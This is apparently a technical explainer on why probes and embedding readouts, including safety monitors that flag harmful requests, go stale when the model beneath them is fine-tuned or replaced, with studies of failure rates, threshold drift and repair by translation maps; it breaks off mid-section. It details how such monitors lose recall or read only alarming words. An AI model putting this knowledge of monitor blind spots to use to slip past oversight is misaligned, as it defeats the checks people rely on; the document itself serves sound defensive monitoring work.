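# Keeping probes and other readouts valid while the model beneath them changes

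## What a readout is, and three ways the representation beneath it can change

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and the last layer produces the output, such as the next word of a text. The list that a model computes internally for an input is its *representation* of that input. The numbers act as coordinates, so each input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number. Representations contain much information that doesn't appear in the output, and people build *readouts* to extract it. A readout is any function that computes something from a representation, such as whether a request is dangerous or which stored document is closest to a query.

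Developers retrain models, fine-tune them (continue the training on new data) or replace them, and they save *checkpoints*, versions of a model at one point in its training. A later version generally computes different numbers for the same input, and this change over time is called *drift*. A readout built for the earlier version still returns a score, with no error message, but the score may no longer mean anything. A readout is *frozen* if its owners leave it unchanged after updating the model, and *stale* if its accuracy has fallen because the representation changed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that frozen safety readouts often go stale after fine-tuning.

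### Probes, embeddings and AUC

The readout that matters most here is the *probe*. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic idea: somebody trains a classifier to predict a property from a model's representations. Suppose a team wants to detect the property "this request could hurt someone". They collect a few hundred requests, have people label each one harmful or harmless, run them all through version 1 of a language model and record the representation *x* at one layer. Then they fit a list of weights *w*, one per coordinate, and an offset *b*, so that the score

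w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

comes out high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. This is a linear probe. In use, the team compares the score of each new request with a threshold, and anything above it triggers a refusal or a more careful check.

The weights *w* pick out a direction in the space, the score measures how far a point lies along that direction, and the threshold is a flat boundary at right angles to it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines models in which the space has between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions, and the probe responds to movement along only one direction. The score doesn't change when *x* moves at right angles to *w*, so a representation can move a long way in those directions without hurting the probe.

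Probes take little compute, because the model computes *x* anyway and the probe adds only one multiplication and sum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch misuse.

An *embedding* is a representation that its makers export for other systems to use. Google's *Embeddings* documentation lists semantic search, classification and clustering among the uses. A search index stores one embedding per document and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (Hu, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams within a company share embeddings. One team trains an embedding model for its own purpose, such as product recommendation, and other teams, often too many to keep track of, use its embeddings to build systems such as fraud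 detectors. When the first team releases a new version, an old fraud detector given the new embeddings makes arbitrary predictions.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe usually ranks harmless requests above harmful ones. The AUC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged even if the probe then classifies every request as dangerous.

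### Why training does not fix the axes

Suppose the team now trains version 2 from scratch, with the same architecture and data, and it performs as well as version 1. Its coordinates will still differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* that components built on the representations from one training run do not work with those from another.

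Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the reason in one line of algebra. Say a layer produces *x* and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix *W*. Take any invertible matrix *R*, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, reverses; a rotation is the simplest case. Replace *x* by *Rx* and *W* by *WR⁻¹*. Then

(WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx,

and everything after that point receives the same numbers as before. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Identical outputs have an identical loss, so the loss gives no ground for choosing one set of axes over another. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the known changes to a network's weights that leave the loss where it was.

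A two-dimensional example shows what this does to a probe. Suppose version 1 represents each request by two numbers, the first high when the request is dangerous and the second high when it concerns computers. The team's probe has weights (1, 0), offset 0 and threshold 0, so its score is the first number. Version 2 rotates version 1's representation by 90 degrees, which sends each point (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁).

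| Request | Harmful? | Version 1 | Probe's score | Version 2 | Same probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour? | yes | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| How do I crash a hospital's life-support software? | yes | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| How do I kill a stuck program? | no | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| How do I bake bread? | no | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

On version 1, the probe classifies all four requests correctly. On version 2, it flags the request about bread and fails to flag the one about attacking the hospital, and its AUC is exactly 0.5. It now detects whether a request is about something other than computers. Version 2 has lost no information, since the distances between requests are unchanged and a new probe with weights (0, 1) classifies all four correctly. The next layer of version 2 has adjusted in the same way, and now uses weights (0,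 1) to detect danger instead of the (1, 0) used in version 1.

Smaller rotations do less damage. After a rotation by an angle θ, the old probe's score is x₁cos θ − x₂sin θ, and in this example all four requests stay on the correct side of the threshold until θ reaches about 63 degrees. The size of a rotation is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, which depends on how far apart the classes are and on what else the rotation moves into the probe's direction.

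Rotations preserve angles, but Cain's algebra also allows stretches, which disturb readouts that rely on closeness. Search systems commonly measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In version 1, the life-support request has a cosine of 0.6 with the poisoning request and −0.6 with the stuck program. If we multiply the second coordinate of every point by 3 and have the next layer divide it by 3, the model's outputs stay the same, but the two cosines become about −0.38 and 0.38. The nearest neighbour of the life-support request is now the routine question about the stuck program.

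Rotating the internal vectors of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can leave its output unchanged even though the network contains nonlinear steps. The blocks of a transformer share a running vector, the residual stream, which each block takes as input and then adds to. A block computes W_out σ(W_in x), where x is that vector and σ is the nonlinear step. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that W_in can cancel the rotation before the vector reaches σ, and W_out can restore it afterwards, so the result is in the rotated coordinates and adds up correctly. Between blocks the network rescales the vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that such a transformer computes the same function when one rotation is applied consistently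 to all its weight matrices. The theorem covers networks with a normalisation step called RMSNorm, and the paper shows how to rewrite the other common kind into that form.

There is less freedom to change the representation at the nonlinear step inside a layer. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that one can still reorder the neurons and, for some nonlinearities, scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that later layers cannot learn to undo an arbitrary rotation there. Even in the residual stream some axes seem to be special, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute to Adam, a standard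 training algorithm. These limits do not keep a frozen probe valid, because reordering alone is enough to break it. Swapping the two coordinates in the table again gives an AUC of 0.5. Brown and colleagues also report that separately trained networks do not settle on the same axes.

The problem is milder when developers fine-tune version 2 from version 1, because version 2 starts with version 1's weights and therefore its coordinates. But the loss still does nothing to keep those coordinates fixed.

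### Three kinds of change

The rotation is the benign extreme. An update can do three different things to a representation, and they call for different responses.

In a *coordinate change*, the representation keeps the same information but encodes it with different numbers. An invertible map *T* turns version 1's representation of every input into version 2's. Anyone who knows *T* can repair the probe without new labels by applying T⁻¹ to the new representation and then using the old weights. *T* need not be a rotation, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) argues that no single type of transformation accounts for the differences between training runs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting risk for safety monitors, which is that the updated model may still encode a distinction that the old probe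 no longer reads reliably.

In an *information change*, the new representation holds less or more information than the old one. Suppose version 2 drops the danger coordinate, so that the attack on the hospital and the stuck program both land on (0, 1). No readout can then tell them apart, and no map back to version 1 can recover the difference. Duan calls this "signal erasure" and contrasts it with "representational drift". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that realigning a probe restores its access to what the model stores but doesn't affect whether the model stores the right content. Loss also comes in degrees. A more flexible readout may still be able to separate two cases that a flat boundary cannot, so "lost to a linear probe" is a weaker finding than "lost". If version 2 instead gains a coordinate for whether the person asking has a legitimate reason, the old probe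 may work as well as before, but it won't use the new coordinate.

A *concept change* splits the concept that the probe was measuring. Suppose version 1 had one coordinate for "could hurt someone" and version 2 replaces it with two. The first, *p*, is 1 if the request leads to physical injury and −1 if not. The second, *q*, is 1 if the request goes against the will of the person affected and −1 if not. In the team's labelled data the two always had the same value, 1 for poisoning and hospital attacks and −1 for baking. If the team fits a new probe with score αp + βq to the old scores of 2 and −2, any weights with α + β = 2 fit perfectly, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). But when a surgeon asks how to make an incision in a patient who has agreed to the operation, *p* is 1 and *q* is −1, so these three probes return 2, −2 and 0.

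To determine which probe is right, someone has to decide what "hurt" was supposed to cover. Nobody had to make that decision while the two properties coincided, and more data of the old kind would not settle it. The problem is not a gap in version 2, which represents the surgeon's case better than version 1 did. The extreme form of this kind of change is an *ontology change*, a change in the basic categories that a system's *world model* (the part that represents what exists and predicts what will happen) uses to describe the world. After an ontology change, the old concept may have no counterpart at all.

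One update can bring about all of these at once, and a fall in AUC does not tell them apart.

### Three grades of validity

To call a readout "still valid" after an update can mean at least three things.

The most literal kind of validity is *same-score validity*, which means that the readout returns the same number for the same input on version 2 as it did on version 1. Checking this requires no labels, only a set of requests to run through both versions. The threshold keeps its meaning, but the readout also repeats every mistake it made on version 1. If the original probe flagged the request about the stuck program because of the word "kill", a readout with perfect same-score validity will keep flagging it.

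*Same-accuracy validity* requires only that the readout agree with human labels as well as it did before. Individual scores and errors may change. For example, a probe that gets 95 requests in 100 right before and after the update may fail on a different five. Whether accuracy is preserved also depends on how it is measured. If the update shifts the four scores in the table from 2, 2, −2, −2 to 5, 5, 1, 1, the AUC is still 1, but at the old threshold of 0 the probe flags all four, including the one about bread. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes a related point about probes on unchanged models. A probe can separate broad collections of harmful and harmless requests very well and still, at the threshold in use, block legitimate requests on a sensitive topic.

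*New-case validity* requires the readout to be right about cases nobody has yet labelled, including kinds of case nobody had in mind when writing the labels. Neither of the other grades guarantees it. Same scores preserves the old probe's behaviour on new cases, including its mistakes. Same accuracy is evidence only about inputs that resemble the test set. If all the harmful requests in that set contain alarming words and none of the harmless ones do, a detector of alarming words will score as well on it as a detector of harm. This is a concern even before the model is updated. Tsatsos concludes that harm probes partly read the appearance of harm, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests do badly on unfamiliar datasets. New-case validity can't be tested directly, because a case is no longer new in this sense once somebody labels it, so the evidence has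 to be indirect, for example from holding back whole categories of request during training.

For a search index or a fraud detector, same-accuracy validity is often enough, because the owners can collect fresh labels next month and can usually tolerate a bad month. Somebody who wants an AI system to go on caring about the same things as it learns more needs more than that. Suppose the system's choices depend on an internal reading of a *value-relevant concept*, one that judgements of good or bad depend on, such as harm or consent. As its world model grows, the system can consider actions that version 1 had no adequate way to represent. There are no labels for those actions, and the old score, if there is one, can't be trusted. A wrong reading is also likely to do the most damage there, because a system that picks the best-scoring option out of many will tend to pick options whose score is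 mistakenly good. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) agree on every request that the team ever labelled. A system that avoids harm as measured by the first would refuse to help the surgeon and would help someone read a partner's messages in secret. With the second, it would help the surgeon and refuse to help read the messages, but it would also help a volunteer into a fatal stunt.

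## Testing whether a frozen probe still works after an update

Same accuracy is the only one of the three grades of validity that a team can check directly with data it already has. The check needs one frozen probe, two versions of the model and a set of labelled inputs. The full test involves more than comparing the two AUCs, because a probe can keep its AUC and still start flagging fifteen times as many harmless requests.

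### The procedure

1. Before the update, save everything that turns an input into a decision: the weights and offset, the layer, the threshold, any constants used to rescale the coordinates, and the rule for combining tokens. (A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes a representation for each, so a probe has to use one token's vector or an average of several.) Set aside labelled inputs that played no part in training the probe.
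2. Run these inputs through the new model and record its representations at the same layer.
3. Score them with the frozen probe and compare the AUC with the old one. Also train a fresh probe on the new model, to find out whether the information is still there.
4. Compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate. *Recall* is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless ones that it flags. For each version of the model, find the threshold at which the probe flags, say, 1% of harmless inputs, and see how many harmful ones it catches there.
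5. Return to the threshold that was in use before the update and measure both rates at that threshold on the new model.
6. Train a classifier on the text of the inputs alone, with no access to the model, and compare its AUC with the probe's.

The labelled test inputs should be of a different kind from the training inputs, because otherwise a probe can score well by recognising a template. Several studies below use XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The same alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorts these prompts into eight groups, trains on seven and tests on the eighth.

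The test inputs should also be in the format that the new model receives in use. Chat models receive each request wrapped in a template, unlike base models, which have had no chat training. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) applied a frozen probe to an OLMo-2 model before and after an update that also introduced a chat template. After the update, the probe flagged about ten times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, but they could not tell how much of the increase came from the template and how much from the new weights.

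If an update barely changed the model, it means little that a frozen probe still works. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested a frozen probe on four models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, and its AUC changed by at most 0.002. But the new representations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the old ones, so Tsatsos dropped these models from the study.

### What a rotation alone should cost

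Tsatsos derives a reference value for the expected loss by assuming that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and that the mean for harmful requests is higher by d′σ. The number d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations.

Draw one score from each class. The difference between them is also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

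AUC = Φ(d′σ / σ√2) = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Now picture each class as a round cloud of points, with the same spread in every direction, and let the probe's weights *w* point from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful one. An update rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ. The score measures only position along *w*, so the gap between the two mean scores shrinks to cos θ times its old size. The spread of the scores is still σ because the clouds are round. The probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of d′, and

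new AUC = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(old AUC)).

For a probe that starts at 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. A 30-degree rotation multiplies this by 0.87, giving 1.11, which lowers the probe's score to Φ(1.11) = 0.87. The table also gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The threshold for that rate lies 2.33σ above the harmless mean, so recall is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

| Rotation | Share of d′ kept | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
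|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.89 | 28% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 22% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.82 | 15% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1% |

At 30 degrees the AUC has fallen by only 0.03, but the probe misses a quarter of the attacks it used to catch. Step 4 is included because the AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and nobody would run a safety probe at most of those rates.

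The AUC scale is also compressed near 1. Under the same assumptions, a probe that starts at 0.90 loses 0.05 after a rotation of 36 degrees, while one that starts at 0.99 loses the same amount only after 48 degrees.

### How often fine-tuning makes a probe stale

Duan tested frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after each of twelve updates. Each probe detects one of four things: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse (using XSTest). Five of the updates are forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven are forms of LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices (an "adapter") that add to them. Duan read each model at six layers and, for each detection task, trained five probes per layer on different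 subsamples of the data. Some quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations (cells) of model, update, task, layer and subsample.

Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A fall in AUC of 0.05 or more counts as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update counts as an operational failure. Only probes that started with an AUC of 0.75 or above are counted.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
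|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, and preserving them often leaves the representation nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve the model's outputs.

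The contrast is large, but there is less independent evidence than the number of cells suggests. Merging an adapter into the weights hardly changes what the model computes, and LoRA and merged LoRA fail in almost exactly the same cells. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells therefore come from only eight training runs, four for each model. Duan repeated one of the fine-tunes with different random seeds and got similar losses.

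The property a probe detects matters about as much as the type of update. Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These figures combine quantized and fine-tuned models. Only 16 quantized cells had a big drop, so the rate among fine-tuned cells must be between 82% and 86% for personal information and between 8% and 12% for refusal.

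Part of this gap arises because AUC compresses differences near its maximum of 1, and the refusal probes started at a median of 0.993, compared with 0.848 for the privacy probes. But the privacy probes still lost more when the median losses are converted to d′, about 31% of their separation compared with about 8% for the refusal probes. Duan offers two guesses about why. Spotting a phone number or an address in otherwise similar text may depend on directions in which representations vary little, and fine-tuning can easily displace those directions. Some of the fine-tunes also trained the models to remove personal information, which changed what the probe was detecting.

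Recall fell more than the AUC, as the table of rotations would suggest. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUC but 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. These probes use synthetic prompts built from templates, so the exact figures may not carry over to real traffic.

In 42 cells, Duan trained a fresh probe on the updated model, and it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Most of the damage was therefore a coordinate change rather than a loss of information, and Duan could repair the stale probes without new labels by fitting a translation map. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also finds that the information survives. It reports that fresh probes for whether a statement is true make fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, however many labels they are trained on.

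### Predicting which probes will fail

Testing every probe after every update takes effort, so Duan also tried to predict the losses beforehand, using a standard statistical model trained on cells with known results. Its inputs are all available before anyone evaluates the updated model: the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original AUC, and measurements on the old model such as the distance between the centres of the two classes.

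A lookup table of average losses already does fairly well, so Duan used the best such table as the baseline. For a family of updates absent from its training data, the predictor's rank correlation with the true losses was 0.72, against 0.58 for the table. For a new property, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62. For a new model, they were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller gain than the minimum Duan had set in advance for a meaningful improvement. The study included only two models, so for this last test the predictor was trained on one and tested on the other.

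A correlation of 0.7 is high enough to decide which probes to test first. If a team had time to recheck 30% of the cells, following the predictor's ranking would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than following the baselines. The correlation is not high enough to justify skipping the test, and Duan says the predictor should not replace measurement.

### Large rotations with almost no loss

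Tsatsos got a much more reassuring result. He trained harm probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One is the developer's chat version. The other is a "distilled" reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

Tsatsos measures rotation using the *safety direction*, which points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. It turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. However, the AUC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on a second benchmark, OR-Bench.

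These losses are smaller than the formula predicts. In the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fresh probe has an AUC of 0.881 and the safety direction has turned by 35 degrees, so the old probe should score about 0.83, but it scored 0.875. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%. In the chat models, the results did not differ consistently from the prediction.

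The results for single models are less certain than those for the group. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and the 95% interval for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes losses as large as 0.045, close to what Duan counts as a big drop. Tsatsos adds that these intervals understate the true uncertainty, because the eight rounds of testing share most of their training data. The better evidence is that all eight successors gave similar results on two sets of prompts.

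Older work on transfer from base to chat models has more mixed results. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models to predict numerical answers that the chat versions refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. On many questions, these probes did about as well on the chat model as probes trained on it, but they did much worse on others, especially those about political figures and invented names. In many of those cases, a probe trained on the chat model also did poorly, so the base-model probe's failure doesn't show that the representation had moved.

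Probes can also keep working through long stretches of a model's initial training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether the model Apertus-8B would answer a question correctly. A probe trained on the model after 400,000 steps had an AUC of 0.74 on the final version, more than two million steps later.

### Why the angle is a poor guide

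In Tsatsos's data, the angle of rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The rotation was also not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

One reason is that the angle includes movement that cannot change the score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions in which a representation can move without affecting any probe in a given set. Suppose the centres of the two classes are 2 units apart along *w*, and an update also moves them 1.15 units apart at right angles to *w*. The line between the centres has turned by 30 degrees, but the gap along *w* is still 2, so the old probe separates the classes as well as before.

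A fresh probe could use the extra separation to do better than the old one ever did. Consistent with this, Tsatsos found that a fresh probe on each of the eight successors had an AUC 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probe had on the base model.

A small angle can also mislead, because real clouds are not round. Suppose the probe again has an AUC of 0.90, and the spread of requests is ten times as large along some other direction as along *w*. A 10-degree rotation that mixes the two directions adds some of this variation to the score. The gap between the classes shrinks by only 2%, but the spread of the scores grows by a factor of √(cos²10° + 100 sin²10°), which is about 2. So d′ halves and the AUC falls to 0.74, the same drop that a 60-degree rotation causes when the clouds are round.

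General measures of similarity between two models have the same weakness, because they don't take the probe into account. Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B using one such measure, CKA, which equals 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry. CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the frozen probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

### Why the two studies disagree

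Duan's results suggest that fine-tuning often ruins a probe, while Tsatsos's suggest that it rarely does. Their results mostly agree on XSTest, which Duan used for refusal probes and Tsatsos used for harm probes. Duan's refusal probes lost a median of only 0.005.

In Duan's grid, about half of the probes for harmful requests did much worse after fine-tuning. The size of the update can't explain why Tsatsos's results differed, since DeepSeek's distillation was a far larger update than Duan's small adapters. A more plausible explanation is how each study built its probes. Duan used the representation of the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at six layers fixed in advance. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the raw text and chose the layer that best separated the classes.

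Shire and Kim's results support this explanation. They too averaged over tokens and chose the best layer, and one of their two datasets is the one Duan used for harmful requests. Across 16 updates between public models, the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA nine times, and none of the probes was stale at the chosen layer by Duan's criteria. At other layers the AUC fell by as much as 0.11, or 0.16 when they let the probe fit its training data more closely.

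So a team can probably avoid much of the loss by choosing the layer carefully, averaging over several tokens and keeping the probe's weights small. This is an inference from studies that differ in several ways. A direct test would apply both kinds of probe to the same fine-tuned models. The inference doesn't extend to personal information, where Duan found the worst losses, because neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim tested a probe for it.

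### When the threshold fails and the AUC does not

The frozen probes in Shire and Kim's study kept their AUC, but many no longer worked as filters. Before each update, Shire and Kim set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then measured the rate again on the new model with the same threshold.

In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. For a service that receives a million requests, nearly all of them harmless, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 150,000.

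The opposite failure, in which the probe misses more attacks, is harder to notice because users complain about false alarms but not about attacks that go through. Between two releases of the Mistral chat model, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and its recall fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC again hardly changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973.

Shire and Kim ran 18 such comparisons. In one group of nine, mostly updates from a base model to its chat version, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, mostly updates from one chat model or training stage to the next, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in prompt format and data, so the type of update may not be the cause. All 18 would have passed Duan's criteria, which use only the AUC.

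The cause is a shift in the scores, which the AUC does not measure. A threshold for 1% false positives lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean harmless score. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the probe flags 9% of harmless requests. Changes in the spread also affect the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim could reproduce the change in that rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases using the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and in 73% using the mean alone.

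Even a shift almost at right angles to the probe direction *w* can change the false-positive rate if it is large enough. After one short fine-tune on safety data, the activations for harmless prompts had shifted in a direction about 88 degrees from *w*. The shift was so large that its small component along *w* still put the false-positive rate off target by a factor of about ten, averaged across layers.

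Checking for this failure requires no new labels. The team keeps the harmless prompts that it used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model and counts how many the probe now flags. In Shire and Kim's tests, across all layers, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and it raised a false alarm in 11% of the others. A rule based on the AUC detected only 2% of the same cases.

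The team uses the same prompts to repair the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, they move it to about the tenth-highest new score, so that the probe again flags 1% of them. This brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Any single threshold is less exact because it depends on about ten prompts, and its true rate would typically fall between 0.7% and 1.3%, depending on the sample.

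Resetting the threshold does not improve the probe's ability to separate the classes. In the Mistral case, recall had risen from 40% to 79% after the update because the probe was flagging more prompts of both classes. With the corrected threshold, recall was 35%. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though the model had not changed.

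### Comparing the probe with the words alone

A frozen probe can pass all of these checks and still detect only alarming words. Step 6 uses a text-only classifier to measure how much of the result could come from vocabulary. This classifier doesn't depend on the model, so its AUC also serves as a baseline that stays the same through every update. A probe whose AUC has fallen to this baseline is no better than a word filter.

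Tsatsos's best text-only classifier counts short sequences of characters and weights them by how rare they are. On XSTest it reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes on the base models. The comparison is fair because alarming words occur in both of XSTest's classes.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, whose harder prompts sound harmful but are benign. Different authors wrote these prompts in a different way. The text classifier scored 0.64 and the four probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84. The old probes ranked prompts as well after distillation as before, though their ranking had always depended partly on how alarming a request sounds. At their default threshold, however, they raised more false alarms, flagging 29% to 42% of the benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

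### What deployment adds to the test

Kramár and colleagues describe what Google requires of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their experiments vary the inputs while keeping the model fixed, and show how much a test on short, simple prompts can miss.

An ordinary linear probe that averages its score over all tokens fails the most. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones, where a harmful request may sit next to hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. Averaging over the whole input dilutes the signal. The researchers' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained only short prompts, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A test set for checking a probe after an update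 therefore needs to include long inputs, conversations with many turns and disguised requests if users send them.

Which errors matter most also depends on the deployment. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many users. With these weights, a rise in the false-positive rate like the one in Mistral-7B would increase the sum far more than a modest loss of recall would.

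Google's researchers also tested a probe combined with a language model that reads the request. The probe alone handles requests with very low or very high scores, and those in between go to the language model. With about 8% of requests passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone. They also found that a combination can make fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The combination relies on two score thresholds, and an update can make both of them wrong. If the scores drift upwards, harmless requests that the probe used to clear will go to the language model, and some that the language model used to clear will be classed as attacks without reaching it. The share of requests passed on is easy to monitor without labels, and a sudden change in it after an update is a reason to run the full test.

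## Fitting a map from the new representation back to the old one

When a coordinate change has made a probe stale, the team can keep both the model and the probe as they are and insert a *translation map* between them, a function that approximates the old representation from the new one. Such maps have worked very well for probes after light fine-tuning. They have worked much less well for search indexes, where a mapped new model often retrieves less than the old model did.

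### How the repair works

The team runs a set of unlabelled inputs through both versions of the model. Each input i yields an old representation oᵢ and a new one nᵢ. The team then looks for the map A that minimises the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖A(nᵢ) − oᵢ‖².

From then on, every request goes through version 2, then through A, then into the old probe.

The 90-degree rotation that broke the harm probe earlier moved the poisoning request from (2, −1) in version 1 to (1, 2) in version 2. The map that fits all four requests sends (n₁, n₂) to (n₂, −n₁). It restores every old point exactly, so the old probe again returns 2, 2, −2 and −2.

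When both the map and the probe are linear, the map adds no work at run time. Write the map as An + t, where A is a matrix and t an offset. The old score is then

w·(An + t) + b = (Aᵀw)·n + (w·t + b),

which is just another linear probe. In the example Aᵀw is (0, 1). A fresh probe trained on labels would have the same weights.

With ordinary least squares, predicting every old coordinate and then taking the probe's weighted sum gives the same result as predicting that sum directly. A team with a single probe could therefore skip the full map, store the old probe's score for each input, and regress those scores on the new representation. A full map is worth fitting when many readouts share it, or when the readout is a search index, which needs the whole vector.

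The equivalence also shows that the repair aims for same-score validity, with the old probe's mistakes included.

### Four kinds of map

*Least squares* allows any matrix and any offset, so it can undo stretches as well as rotations, and the two representations can have different numbers of dimensions. But if both have 3,584 dimensions, the matrix has 12.8 million entries to estimate. Each row is a regression with 3,585 unknowns, so a map fitted to fewer inputs than that can match the sample perfectly and still be useless on other inputs. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large entries.

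Least-squares predictions also vary less than the values they predict. If the new representation explains half of the variance in the old scores of harmless requests, the mapped scores have only 0.71 times the old standard deviation. A threshold that was 2.33 old standard deviations above the mean is now 3.3 new ones above it, and if the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.05%. The probe will also miss more attacks, so the team should reset the threshold after the repair, just as it would after an update.

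*Orthogonal Procrustes* allows only rotations and reflections, and it has an exact solution. Put the old vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix O, and the new ones as the columns of N. A rotation R doesn't change lengths, so

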